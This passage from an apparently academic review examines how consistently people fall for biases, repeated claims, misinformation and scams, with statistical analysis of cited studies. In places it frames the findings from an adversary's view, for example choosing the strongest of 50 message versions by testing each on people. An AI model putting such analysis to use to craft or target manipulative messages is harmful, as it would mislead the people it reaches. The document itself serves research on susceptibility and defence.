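Fünderich, Beinhauer and Renkewitz (2025), in *Under my umbrella*, show that the average answer on a rating scale limits how far the answers can spread. On a scale from 0 to 6, answers that average 3 can have a standard deviation of up to 3, but answers that average 5.5 cannot exceed about 1.7. Cohen's d divides the shift in the average by this spread. If a message moves the average from 3 to 3.5, the smallest possible d is 0.17, but if it moves the average from 5.5 to 6, the smallest possible d is 0.43. Two sites can therefore have the same shift in points but different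 values of d, or the same d but different shifts, so using d can create heterogeneity or hide it. This problem applies to ratings such as agreement with the Washington quotation, but not to the anchoring questions, where people gave their own numbers.

### The 2025 exchange over population differences

Krefeld-Schwalb, Hua and Johnson (2025), in *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*, dispute the conclusion that populations matter little. They cite an earlier study, which two of them worked on, that tested several biases on deliberately different samples, ten online and one of students in a laboratory. Across that study and two smaller ones, their estimates of H ranged from 1.7 to 9.6, far above the median of 1.08.

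*Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the data. It set aside the two smaller studies, which had only two samples each, because H is uninformative with so few samples. It added a fifth effect that the original team had planned to test but left out. It also recalculated everything without participants who had failed an attention check, which cut their number from 6,438 to 4,037.

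| Effect | H with everyone | H without inattentive participants |
|---|---|---|
| Default: people keep the option already selected | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Framing | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Less is better: people value the smaller of two offers more when they see each alone | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Sunk cost: people persist because they have already paid | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Local warming: a warm day strengthens belief in climate change | 1.0 | 1.0 |

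Removing people also lowers H simply because smaller samples have more sampling error. Converting the framing figures back into τ avoids this problem. If the samples were about equal in size and choices were split fairly evenly, the standard deviation of the true framing effect across samples was about 12 percentage points with everyone included and about 7 without inattentive participants. Attention thus seems to explain much of the variation, but not all.

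We can learn little from the absence of variation in the local warming effect, since the average effect was close to zero. The reply has stronger evidence from three samples recruited through one online marketplace, Prolific. One was general, one American and one British, and their results were remarkably similar. This suggests that much of the variation came from how the marketplaces recruit and screen people and less from differences between nations.

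For the question of transfer, however, the figures that include all participants may be more relevant. Dropping inattentive participants makes sense for studying a bias, but someone who sends a misleading message cannot restrict it to attentive readers. A message that depends on careful reading will work less well on people who skim, wherever they live.

### Risk, delay and illusions across countries

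Some replication projects were designed to compare countries. According to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, people choosing between gambles prefer a sure gain to a larger risky one, take risks to avoid a sure loss, and give small probabilities too much weight. Their original evidence came from 20 choices, which they arranged into 13 contrasts. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave these choices to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currencies and amounts. The results replicated for 94% of the items and 12 of the 13 contrasts, though some effects were smaller than in the original. In a few countries, every contrast replicated.

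These figures show whether a pattern appeared, but its size can vary even if it appears everywhere. *How does decision-making change during challenging times?* cites a study of 53 nations that found substantial variation in how strongly people respond to gains, losses and probabilities. In that study, 94% of the Italians became more willing to gamble when gains turned into losses. This shift largely disappeared in newer data gathered during periods of great uncertainty, so circumstances may matter as much as nationality.

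There is little evidence from outside industrial societies. *Risk Attitude in the DuLong Minority Ethnicity of China* (Tan, Li and Zhang, 2021) tested 37 villagers from a people of about 4,000. As the theory predicts, the villagers sought risk when they had a small chance of a gain and avoided it when they faced a small chance of a loss. A sample this small can suggest that the pattern exists there but cannot measure its size precisely.

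Anlló, Bavard and colleagues conclude in *Comparing experience and description based economic preferences across 11 countries* that choices based on descriptions are "more permeable to cultural factors" than choices people learn from experience. If so, an adversary that steers people through rewards, like the ones in the previous section, might work across cultures more easily than one that relies on wording.

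*The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri et al., 2022) reports a similar test of choices between smaller payments now and larger ones later. The researchers tested 13,629 people in 61 countries and found the same departures from consistent choice throughout, although choices also varied with economic inequality and people's financial circumstances.

The long-running dispute over visual illusions is about the Müller-Lyer figure, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. In the 1960s, Segall, Campbell and Herskovits reported that the illusion was strong for Americans and very weak for some African foragers. One explanation was that people who grow up among rectangular buildings learn to read the arrowheads as corners. Amir and Firestone reject this account in *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (2025). They note that the illusion also affects animals and people blind from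 birth who feel the figure by touch, and that it still occurs in versions without straight lines. Their evidence makes it unlikely that buildings cause the illusion, but does not show that the illusion is equally strong in every population.

### Differences between versions of an input

Changing the experimental design usually changes an effect more than changing the population does. Holzmeister and colleagues also collected 11 estimates of how much an effect varies when researchers test the same hypothesis with different designs on people from one population. Ten come from *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (2020), a project that tested each of five hypotheses with 12 or 13 designs. The median τ was 0.23, about four times the 0.06 for differences between populations. This gap may be partly because the designs differed more from one another than the populations did.

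Biases that share a name can also differ greatly in strength. Anchoring worked at every site in Many Labs 1, where the questions presented the number directly. Many Labs 2 tested a number that was only part of the surroundings, and the effect was 0.04, compared with 0.30 originally, according to FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in a catalog of replications. In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, changing the framing of one problem raised the share of people who avoided risk from 56% to 84%. In another problem, 11% of people said they would spend 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 item, and 7% said they would for a $125 item, a difference that could easily be chance.

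The clearest comparison of versions comes from a harmless task. Simmons and Simonsohn (2019), in *Heterogeneity Is Replicable*, showed Americans a rounded shape and a jagged one and asked which of two names belonged to the rounded shape. They used 50 pairs of Dutch names, each pairing a girl's name with a boy's. In the first round, 508 people judged ten pairs each. People generally gave the girl's name to the rounded shape, but the effect ranged from 0.71 for Nora and Thijs to slightly below zero for Liz and Luca. I² across the 50 pairs was 78%.

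Nearly two years later, Simmons and Simonsohn repeated all 50 tests, almost entirely with new people. The effects in the two rounds had a correlation of 0.77, close to the limit of about 0.79 that sampling error would have imposed if every pair had the same true effect both times. The pairs therefore differed widely in their effects, but each worked about as well on the second group as on the first.

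Someone searching for an exploit can therefore write 50 versions of a message, try each on about 100 people and keep the best, without knowing anything about the individuals who will receive it. The winner will probably do less well when tried again, because luck helped it win. With a correlation of 0.77, its lead over the average version should shrink by only about a quarter, at least among people from the same pool. Both rounds used American workers on the same online marketplace, so the experiment did not test whether the ranking of the names would hold in other countries.

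A project that tests one wording of each bias tends to underestimate the best universal exploit. Because results differ little between sites, a wording found to be stronger at one university would probably also be stronger at another.

### Similar averages and different individuals

These comparisons are all between groups, and groups with the same average can contain very different people. In Many Labs 1, the framing effect for the disease problem corresponds to a difference of about 29 percentage points between the two wordings, if choices were split about evenly overall. At least 29% of people must then choose differently depending on the wording, but the other 71% could be immune. If every site had the same mixture of susceptible and immune people, every site would show the same effect. So although the effect transfers almost perfectly between groups, these data cannot show that the disease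 problem misleads most people, which a universal exploit must do.

Anchoring comes closer to a universal effect. If the answers in each group follow a bell curve, the effect sizes imply that at least 63% to 77% of people, depending on the question, would give a higher estimate with the high anchor than with the low one for the number of babies born per day, the height of Everest and the population of Chicago. For the distance to New York, the minimum is 44%. These figures are rough because Klein and colleagues describe the anchoring answers as highly erratic. They also can't show whether the people who resisted one anchor resisted the others, because that requires tracking each person across questions.

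## Repeated-measures experiments: whether everyone shows an average bias

Suppose a misleading message raises agreement with a claim by 5 points on average. Everyone might move 5 points (the uniform case), or half the people might move 10 points while the other half don't move at all (the split case). In the uniform case, the message is a weak universal exploit. In the split case, it fails on half the population, and a sender might gain by finding a different message for that half.

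### Experiments that treat each person once

In most persuasion experiments, a participant either sees the message or doesn't. As Volkmann (2020) explains in *On the Relationship between Treatment Effect Heterogeneity and the Variability Ratio*, nobody can observe one person's ratings with and without the message at the same time. The experimenter can only compare the ratings of two groups, and those ratings can be the same whether the message affects everyone equally or affects some people more than others.

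| | Rating without the message | Rating with it, uniform case | Rating with it, split case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the people | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| The other half | 45 | 50 | 45 |

In both cases, the untreated group has equal numbers of 40s and 45s, and the treated group has equal numbers of 45s and 50s. No analysis of these two groups could show which case is real, however many people took part.

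Asking for a rating before the message only partly helps. Volkmann writes a treated person's final score as the sum of their starting score, the change that would have happened anyway, and the effect of the treatment. Subtracting the starting score leaves the other two mixed together.

### Comparing the spread of two groups

Researchers who study treatments for depression and schizophrenia have looked to the spread of patients' outcomes for indirect evidence that effects differ between people. A treatment that adds the same amount to everyone leaves the standard deviation unchanged. Let ν be the treated group's standard deviation divided by the control group's. If ν differs from 1 by more than sampling error, the effects must differ.

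The reverse does not hold. Let σ₀ be the standard deviation of outcomes without treatment, σ_δ the standard deviation of the effects, and ρ the correlation between a person's untreated outcome and their effect. Then

ν² − 1 = (σ_δ² + 2ρσ_δσ₀) / σ₀²

If ρ is negative, the two terms on the right can cancel. This happens when the people who would have scored lowest gain the most, as in the split case above. Since ρ is unobservable, the data only limit the spread of effects to a range:

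|1 − ν| ≤ σ_δ/σ₀ ≤ 1 + ν

If ν is 1 and ratings without the message have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard deviation of the effects could be anywhere from 0 to 40 points. Volkmann also simulated a population with an average effect of zero and a ratio of 1, and the effects still varied as much as the untreated outcomes.

The test is weak even without such cancellation. In the split case, the effects have a standard deviation of 5 points. If untreated ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and are uncorrelated with the effects, the treated group's standard deviation rises only to 20.6. An experimenter would need about 8,500 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting this increase, but only about 250 per group for the same chance of detecting the average shift of 5 points. A correlation of −0.125 between untreated ratings and effects would eliminate the increase.

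### Yes-or-no answers

Many studies record a choice, such as a vote or a purchase, instead of a rating. People can then appear to respond differently even when a message moves them all equally. Suppose people's support for a proposal ranges from 0 to 100, and they vote yes if it is above 50. Support averages 50 among younger people and 30 among older people, and in both groups it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. A message then raises everybody's support by exactly 5 points.

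| | Yes votes without the message | Yes votes with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 50.0% | 69.1% | 19.1 points |
| Older people | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 points |

More young people started just below the cutoff for voting yes, which is the only reason the message seems to work four times as well on them. Individuals can also seem to respond differently when the message moves them equally. Someone who starts at 47 switches to yes, while someone who starts at 30 moves just as far and still votes no.

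Fu and Slough (2025), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and Causal Mechanisms*, show that differences in a treatment's effect between groups are poor evidence about why the treatment works. In their example, a natural disaster changes how voters feel about an incumbent, but researchers record only whom they vote for. Even if voters' prior opinions of the incumbent don't influence how the disaster affects them, its effect on votes will generally vary with those opinions. The mistake may be common. Of 125 articles from 2021 in three leading political science journals that reported different effects for different groups, 82% treated the differences as evidence about the underlying process.

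Comparing spreads does not help when a study has a yes-or-no outcome, because the standard deviation then depends only on the share of people who say yes. A finer rating scale works better, although people whose ratings are near the ends of the scale have less room to move.

A campaign that cares only about votes can still use the pattern in the table by sending its message to the young, but that is a choice of whom to contact, not of which message to send. If one message moves everyone's support by 5 points and another moves everyone's by 3, the stronger message is at least as good for every voter, so tailoring gains nothing. It would be more informative if a message raised yes votes in one group and lowered them in another. The message would then have to move the two groups' support differently, because a cutoff can hide a positive shift but cannot make it negative.

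### Many trials per person

An experimenter can better estimate individual effects by testing each person many times in both conditions and comparing that person's two averages. This works if one trial does not change the response to the next, which is easier to arrange with quick, simple tasks than with political arguments.

The personal averages still contain noise. Suppose each person rates 20 claims with a misleading cue and 20 without, and a person's ratings vary across claims with a standard deviation of 20 points. Each person's measured effect then has a standard error of 6.3 points. In the uniform case, about 21% of people would appear to move against the cue, although everyone truly moves 5 points toward it. In the split case, 28% would. Counting the people who appear to resist the cue is therefore a poor way to find out whether anyone does.

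However, the experimenter can estimate the noise from how much each person's own answers vary across repeated trials. Noise alone can explain a spread of about 6.3 points in the measured effects across people. In the split case the spread would be 8.1 points, and the excess would come from real differences between people.

Haaf and Rouder (2019), in *Some do and some don’t?*, built a method on this idea. They object to sorting participants one by one into those who show an effect and those who don't, since noise will make people look more different than they are. They instead write down several possible populations and compare how well each predicts the whole data set. If θᵢ is person i's true effect, the effect an experimenter would measure with unlimited trials, the five models are:

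- Null: θᵢ = 0 for everyone.
- Common effect: θᵢ is the same positive number for everyone.
- Positive effects: θᵢ varies, but is above zero for everyone.
- Spike and slab: θᵢ is exactly zero for some people and positive for the rest.
- Unconstrained: θᵢ follows a bell curve, so some people may have a true effect in the reverse direction.

The comparison yields a Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that two models assign to the observed data. A flexible model spreads its predictions over more possible results, so the Bayes factor favors a stricter model when both are compatible with the data. Bayes factors also depend on which effect sizes the analyst considers plausible beforehand, and Haaf and Rouder reran their comparisons under several such assumptions.

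They applied the method to three existing experiments on reaction times. In the priming task, people judged whether a digit was above or below 5, just after another digit had flashed for 16 or 18 milliseconds. In the color Stroop task, they named the color of a word that spelled a color, and were slower when the two didn't match. In the location Stroop task, the word "LEFT" or "RIGHT" appeared on one side of the screen, and people reported which side it was on.

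| Task | People | Average effect | Best model | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priming | 33 | about 4 ms | Common effect | 30 to 1 over spike and slab |
| Color Stroop | 38 | 91 ms | Positive effects | 8 to 1 over unconstrained, 23 to 1 over spike and slab |
| Location Stroop | 38 | 12 ms | Spike and slab | 3.5 to 1 over common effect |

The priming result shows that individual scores can mislead. Measured effects ranged from about −20 to +30 milliseconds, yet the best explanation was that everyone had the same tiny effect. The evidence for a mixture in the location task is weak, and it disappeared when Haaf and Rouder assumed beforehand that effects would be larger. A mixture is still plausible, because people could do that task without reading the word. When the original experimenters forced people to read it, by adding occasional trials on which the word "STOP" told them not to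 respond, the effect became much larger. People may therefore escape a bias by not taking in the input that causes it, even if that input affects everyone who does take it in.

### Repeated statements

Reaction times are very different from beliefs. Among judgment biases, researchers have used this method most thoroughly to test the truth effect, or illusory truth, in which people find a statement more believable if they have seen it before. Trivia claims suit the method because an experimenter can write hundreds of them. Anchoring could be tested similarly, with a new quantity on each trial. The disease problem from the previous section is much less suitable, because someone who has read it in terms of lives saved will probably recognize it when it is reworded in terms of deaths.

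*Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability* (Calio, Nadarevic and Musch, 2025) describes an earlier reanalysis of eight data sets that compared models in much the same way. In five of the data sets, it found that some people truly rated repeated statements as less believable than new ones. If so, repeating a lie would make it more believable to most people and less believable to others. But the reanalysis did not include a spike-and-slab model, so it did not test whether a mixture of affected and unaffected people would explain the data equally well.

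Calio and colleagues then tested whether the same people show the effect each time. In their first experiment, 166 people sorted 20 trivia statements by topic and later rated the truth of those statements and 20 new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. About a week later, they did the same with other statements. Repetition raised the average rating by 0.19 points in the first session and 0.18 in the second, and 64% and 63% of people, respectively, showed a positive effect. But the correlation between people's effects in the two sessions was 0.04. When the researchers split the ratings from a single session into random halves, the effects in the two halves were also barely correlated.

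The study does not establish that everyone responds to repetition equally. The standard deviation of the personal scores, calculated from the published statistics, was about 0.44 points. If half the people had a stable effect of 0.38 points and the other half had none, scores from the two sessions should correlate at about 0.19, which is at the upper end of the study's 95% confidence interval. An experiment with 166 people and 40 ratings per session can barely distinguish this case from one in which everyone has the same effect.

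Longer experiments do find stable differences between people. De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025), in *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, tested 113 people in one experiment and 430 in another, each with five sessions over 33 days, and collected 200 judgments per person, or 108,600 in total. The effect of repetition ranged from practically absent to large, and a person's susceptibility was stable over time. They found no evidence that repetition consistently made anyone more skeptical. The reversals in the earlier reanalysis could be real but temporary, for instance if someone noticed the repetition that day and suspected a trick.

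*The Truth Effect Depends on Need for Cognition*, a March 2026 conference talk by Zajdler, Rouder and Schnuerch, also reports two groups of people, one with a positive effect and one with none. People who enjoy demanding thought were more likely to be in the affected group, so enjoying it apparently doesn't protect against the effect. These newer results come from a preprint and a talk, but both fit the split case better than the uniform one. Repetition works on many people, has no effect on some, and seems to backfire consistently on few or none.

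### Strong effects that rank people badly

An effect can be easy to demonstrate on average and still be nearly useless for telling people apart. Psychologists call this the reliability paradox. Reliability is the share of the variance in people's scores that comes from true differences between them, and it equals the correlation to expect if everyone took the same test twice. For an effect measured as the difference between two conditions with K trials each,

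reliability = σ_θ² / (σ_θ² + 2σ²/K)

where σ_θ is the standard deviation of true effects across people and σ is the variation between one person's trials. The average effect does not appear in the formula. Small differences between people make an average easier to establish, because every new participant shows much the same thing, but they also lower the reliability.

Haaf and Rouder give typical values for tasks like theirs: an average effect of 50 milliseconds, with standard deviations of 30 milliseconds for true effects across people and 300 milliseconds for single responses. With 40 people and 100 trials per condition, the average would be six standard errors above zero, which is overwhelming evidence of an average effect, but the reliability of the individual scores would be only 0.33. Raising it to 0.8 would take 800 trials per condition.

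Zajdler and Schnuerch's *A Psychometrics of Individual Differences in the Truth Effect* reanalyzed many published data sets and found that individual truth-effect scores typically have low reliability. The paper reports that adding trials does not always solve this, but that a better choice of statements, tasks and participants can make good measurement feasible. *Qualitative Individual Differences are Useful, but Reliability Should be Assessed*, a commentary on model comparisons, argues that using hierarchical Bayesian models does not remove the need to check reliability.

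Low reliability also makes it harder to detect the traits that a sender might use to pick targets. If a personality trait truly correlates at 0.3 with susceptibility to repetition, but the susceptibility scores have a reliability of 0.1, a study will find a correlation of about 0.1 even with a perfect measure of the trait. Calio and colleagues recount that studies of personality and the truth effect have often contradicted each other, and low reliability may be why.

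Tailoring messages poses an even harder measurement problem, because the sender needs to know which of two messages moves a person more, and the difference between two noisy measurements has the noise of both. In the first section, the gains from tailoring with two equally strong messages were 5.6 points if their effects were uncorrelated and 1.8 points if they were highly correlated. Those figures assume that the sender knows every person's true response. If the sender instead chooses from measured responses with a reliability of 0.33, the gains fall to about 3.3 and 0.4 points.

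A company that observes the same people thousands of times could average away much of this noise, but it would gain from personalization only if people really differ. We can't tell from an unreliable score whether people are alike or just badly measured.

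## Questionnaire and test-battery studies: whether the same people are misled by everything

A person who believes repeated statements too readily might also be easily misled by clever wording, irrelevant numbers and fake invoices, or might be careful about everything else. The formula in the first section gives each person a single value for general susceptibility. That value describes a trait only if the people most swayed by one kind of trick are also the most swayed by other kinds. Otherwise it is an average of unrelated weaknesses, and someone who resists one trick may easily fall for another.

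To find out whether the same people are misled by everything, psychologists give many tests to the same people and use factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. The first factor is the one that explains the most, as general intelligence does for tests of reasoning and vocabulary. If the first factor of susceptibility is strong, someone who falls for one trick will probably fall for others, but if it is weak, we can predict little from one failure about the next. If a single factor accounts for all the correlations between tests, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their correlations with that factor. Two tests that each correlate at 0.7 with the factor will correlate at 0.49 with each other, and two that each correlate at 0.3 with it will correlate at only 0.09.

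### Batteries of cognitive biases

Many biases show up only as a difference between people's answers to two versions of a question. A battery (a set of tests given to the same people) therefore has to include both versions for everyone, usually far apart in the questionnaire. Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, reviewed such batteries and concluded that scores on different biases correlate weakly. Factor analyses usually find at least two factors, which suggests no single factor underlies all the biases.

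Researchers often summarize how consistently a battery ranks people with Cronbach's alpha, which would be 1 if every task ranked them identically. For k tasks with an average correlation of r, and scores on a common scale,

alpha = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Berthet cites an alpha of 0.48 for a battery of 15 classic tasks, which implies an average correlation between tasks of about 0.06. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, collected responses from 1,279 people to two versions of a 13-task survey. The alphas were 0.37 and 0.23, which imply average correlations of about 0.04 and 0.02, and the two versions produced very different factors. *The persistence of cognitive biases in financial decisions across economic groups* reports a similar result for ten biases in 3,346 people. Only two forms of overconfidence, which partly overlap by definition,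 correlated with each other.

Most of these tasks consisted of one question, so the scores were unreliable. As with the truth effect, this makes real correlations look weaker, and here the noise is in both scores:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If two biases truly correlated at 0.3 and each were measured by a single question with a reliability of 0.2, the observed correlation would be 0.06. The weak correlations between single questions are therefore compatible with a moderately broad trait.

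Longer tests allow a fairer comparison. Berthet describes a battery by Teovanović and colleagues that used several items for each of seven biases and had reliabilities above 0.7 for all but hindsight bias. At that level, noise would reduce a true correlation of 0.3 only to 0.21. Berthet still describes the correlations between such tests as low and treats the tests as independent. But many psychologists would call 0.21 low, so the longer tests rule out a strong general factor more convincingly than a weak one. In *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, Berthet and de Gardelle (2023) found studies of individual differences in 41 biases and concluded that some known biases still lack reliable tests.

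Scoring can also create the appearance of a general factor. In one common framing test, people rate two versions of a problem from 1 to 6, and their score is the absolute difference between the ratings. Someone who answered at random would have an average difference of about 1.9 points and look highly susceptible to framing. Random answers also produce mistakes on other tests, so a few careless participants could make unrelated biases correlate. Berthet recommends keeping the sign of the difference, because random errors in opposite directions then cancel out.

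One bias can carry over between topics even if different biases aren't correlated across people. *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* reports that people learned more from outcomes that agreed with a cue than from those that contradicted it. The size of this confirmation bias was moderately stable between a task about pain and one about mental effort, with just under 100 people in each task and at least 24 trials per person.

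Vision researchers have a similar dispute about illusions. Grzeczkowski, Clarke and colleagues (2017), in *About individual differences in vision*, compared several classic illusions and found a significant correlation for only one pair. Makowski and colleagues (2023), however, tested 250 people on ten illusions and found a general factor. They calculated susceptibility from errors and response times using the same task format for every illusion, and that shared format may partly explain why the scores correlated.

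### Three ways to believe a false claim

Tests of misinformation usually ask people to judge a mixture of true and false headlines. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla each accept half of the false ones. Ana also accepts half of the true ones, so she can't tell them apart. Ben accepts 90% of the true ones, so he can partly tell them apart but is too inclined to believe headlines in general. Carla accepts 80% of the false headlines that favor her political party and 20% of those that favor the other. All three have the same error rate on false headlines, but they need different help and would fall for different messages.

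In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) measured these three tendencies separately. Let H be the share of true claims a person accepts, and F the share of false claims they accept. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

- Truth sensitivity = z(H) − z(F). It is zero for someone who accepts true and false claims equally often.
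- Acceptance threshold = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. It is higher for people who reject more claims of both kinds.
- Myside bias = the threshold for claims that go against the person's own side, minus the threshold for claims that favor it.

In the first of two studies, 274 American Democrats and Republicans judged 80 political headlines, half of them true. In the second, 222 people, mostly British, judged 80 statements about COVID-19 vaccines. Everyone also completed 15 measures of personality and thinking style. To avoid using the same answers as both predictor and outcome, the researchers calculated the three tendencies from half of the claims and used them to predict which false claims people accepted in the other half. Each tendency contributed independently to the predictions, except in one of the 12 tests in the second study.

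*Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* (Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues, 2026) used some of the same kinds of measures. In the study, 634 people at Chilean universities, mostly students, judged 32 headlines about COVID-19. The table shows how four measures correlated with the share of false claims people accepted.

| Measure | Politics (Hubeny and colleagues) | Vaccines (Hubeny and colleagues) | COVID-19 (Puebla and colleagues) |
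|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection: solving problems with a tempting wrong answer | −0.19 | −0.27 | −0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking: saying that one considers opposing evidence | −0.31 | −0.36 | not measured |
| Receptivity to pseudo-profound statements: rating impressive nonsense as meaningful | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Belief in conspiracies | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

The correlations are consistent but modest, and the largest accounts for only about 15% of the variation between people. The Chilean figures may be too low, since participants accepted only about one false headline in ten, which left little room for individual differences. Truth sensitivity scores from the odd-numbered and even-numbered headlines correlated at just 0.40.

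Hubeny and colleagues then tested whether the four measures in the table predict truth sensitivity separately or through something they share. In both studies, one general factor, which they call reflective open-mindedness, predicted truth sensitivity. Some measures also predicted it independently of this factor, but none did so in both studies. This is some of the best evidence for a broad trait, but the trait concerns telling true from false, which covers only one of the three ways to believe a false claim.

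None of the 15 measures consistently predicted the acceptance threshold or myside bias. Ten had seemed likely to predict myside bias, including actively open-minded thinking, which some psychologists define as a disposition to avoid it. Unreliable scores probably don't explain the result, because alpha for the two tendencies ranged from 0.70 to 0.91. Hubeny and colleagues suggest that the tendencies may be specific to a topic or may depend on traits they did not measure. Each study had different participants, so they couldn't check whether people who favored their own side about politics also did so about vaccines.

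Beliefs about the topic also seem to matter. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reports that conservatives judged misinformation from conservative sources to be more accurate than liberals did, and that the reverse held for liberal sources. Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen (2026), in *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, added seven rhetorical techniques to true and false claims and showed them to 5,121 people in five European countries. The techniques had more influence on people with extreme beliefs about climate change. Someone with extreme views on climate change but not on vaccines might therefore respond very differently to the same technique on the two topics.

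### Questionnaires about persuasion and gullibility

*We will make you like our research* (Modic, Anderson and Palomäki, 2018) presents Susceptibility to Persuasion II, a self-report scale designed to measure how easily people are misled. Its 54 items fall into ten groups, which cover self-control, social influence, sensation seeking, attitudes to advertising and other traits that earlier research had linked to fraud. In a sample of 779 online workers, mostly from India and the United States, the whole scale had an alpha of about 0.95.

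A long scale can have a high alpha without measuring a single trait. This scale has ten groups of four to six similar items, and alpha within the groups averages about 0.86. If the groups were unrelated, the whole scale would still have an alpha of about 0.7. The actual figure of 0.95 requires some overlap between groups, but part of that overlap could come from a habit of agreeing with questionnaire items regardless of their content, which would look the same as a single trait in the total score.

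Modic and colleagues checked their scale against people's own reports of whether they had found scams plausible, responded to them or lost money. Both the scale and the reports depend on what people notice and will admit. Someone who never realized that a charity was fake cannot report it, and someone embarrassed about a loss may deny both the loss and the trait being measured. Gullibility scales that ask people how easily others fool them have the same weakness, since people who judge others poorly may also judge themselves poorly.

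Tests of receptivity to pseudo-profound statements avoid some of this, because they record a judgment instead of a self-description. Participants rate the depth of sentences that a computer assembled at random, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". A high score can still reflect generous ratings of everything, so some versions add mundane or meaningful sentences for comparison. Wood, Jawadi and Hengerer (2024), in *ABSTRACT THOUGHT LEADS TO UNPARALLELED BEAUTY*, found a correlation of 0.27 between this receptivity and the appeal of fraudulent investment pitches among 92 young adults. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.45. Participants rated the pitches as well as the sentences, so generous raters would have scored high on each.

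Self-descriptions predict performance to some extent. In the studies by Hubeny and colleagues, actively open-minded thinking, a self-report, predicted errors on headlines somewhat better than cognitive reflection, which is measured by having people solve problems. Other self-reports did worse. Intellectual humility correlated at −0.17 with accepting false political headlines but at −0.01 with accepting false statements about vaccines, and self-esteem and identification with like-minded people predicted neither. Judgments in a questionnaire are also an imperfect guide to behavior, because participants know they are taking a test and lose nothing if they fail.

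### Scams and phishing

Phishing is the use of messages that imitate a trustworthy sender to obtain passwords or other personal information. Measures of susceptibility to it vary widely in realism. *Predicting User Susceptibility to Phishing Based on Multidimensional Features* counted 609 of 1,105 volunteers as successfully attacked solely because they said in a questionnaire that they would click on a fake link. Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It’s the deceiver and the receiver*, had people judge 40 phishing and genuine emails and choose whether to keep each one, delete it or find out more. Including genuine emails matters because someone who deletes everything avoids every scam but also loses legitimate messages.

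Companies can observe whether employees actually click on phishing links by sending them fake phishing emails. According to *Real or bogus*, J.P. Morgan sent one to its 250,000 employees, and 20% clicked on the link. But one email per person cannot show whether the same employees would click next time, and a public test that exposed everyone to many types of deception would be hard to arrange.

Sarno and Allan (2026) came closer to testing breadth directly in *Untangling the Web of Deceit*. A representative sample judged whether emails, text messages, news headlines, social media accounts and voicemails were deceptive or legitimate. People who had trouble with one kind tended to have trouble with the others. Sarno and Allan also found that cognitive reflection and familiarity with digital technology helped modestly. But all five tasks asked for the same sort of judgment in one session, so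 effort and attention would raise or lower all of a person's scores together.

Reports from people who met real scammers give a more mixed picture. DeLiema, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Does One Size Fit All?*, surveyed 1,375 people in the United States and Canada who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organization. Of these, 719 had responded to the scammer and 307 had lost money. The people at risk differed by type of scam:

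- Men, people with higher incomes and people with a college education were more likely to lose money to scams that offered an opportunity, such as an investment or a prize.
- People who had attended college were less likely to respond to phishing.
- People who could not have raised $2,000 in an emergency were more likely to lose money to false opportunities but less likely to respond to threats, such as a fake tax demand.

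These contrasts are weaker evidence for separate weaknesses than they appear, because responding to a scam and losing money to it are different steps. A trait may make people ignore most approaches but lose more money when they do respond. The survey also didn't follow the same person through several types of scam. DeLiema and colleagues list financial literacy as a protection against threats in their results, but deny that it is one in their discussion.

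Three risk factors were common to most types of scam: not having heard of the scam, being lonely, and thinking that the scammer seemed official. Only loneliness resembles a general trait. Knowledge of a scam protects against that particular scam, and in this survey it reduced vulnerability by up to 86%. The effect of seeming official looks more like a strength of the message than a weakness in particular people. Bruns and colleagues likewise found that appeals to authority increased agreement with false claims relative to true ones. The survey evidence is less direct, because people described the scammer afterwards, and those who had lost money had an obvious reason to remember the scammer as convincing. *The Cyberpsychology of Deception*, a review of 18 studies, also lists authority, along with impulsivity and trust, as a recurring influence on who complies with scams, but concludes that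 the psychological factors differ by scam type and context.

### Age, education and expertise

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, combined the original data from 31 American experiments, in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgments of headlines. They distinguished between people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones and their general tendency to answer "true". On average, people judged 68% of headlines correctly.

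| Characteristic | Telling true from false | Tendency to answer "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Older age | better | lower |
| More education | no clear difference | slightly higher |
| Higher cognitive reflection | better | lower |
| Republican rather than Democrat | worse | slightly higher |
| Female rather than male | no clear difference | slightly lower |
| Headline favors the person's party | no clear difference | higher |

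The result for age contradicts the stereotype that older people are gullible, though those who take online surveys are probably more at ease with technology than others their age. Wood and colleagues also found, in a sample of 213, that older adults did better on pseudo-profound statements, partly because they had larger vocabularies. But in *Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world*, which covers 4,733 people in five countries, older people were less susceptible in Ireland, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States but more susceptible in Mexico. Sultan and colleagues also note that older Americans share more false news even though they judge it better.

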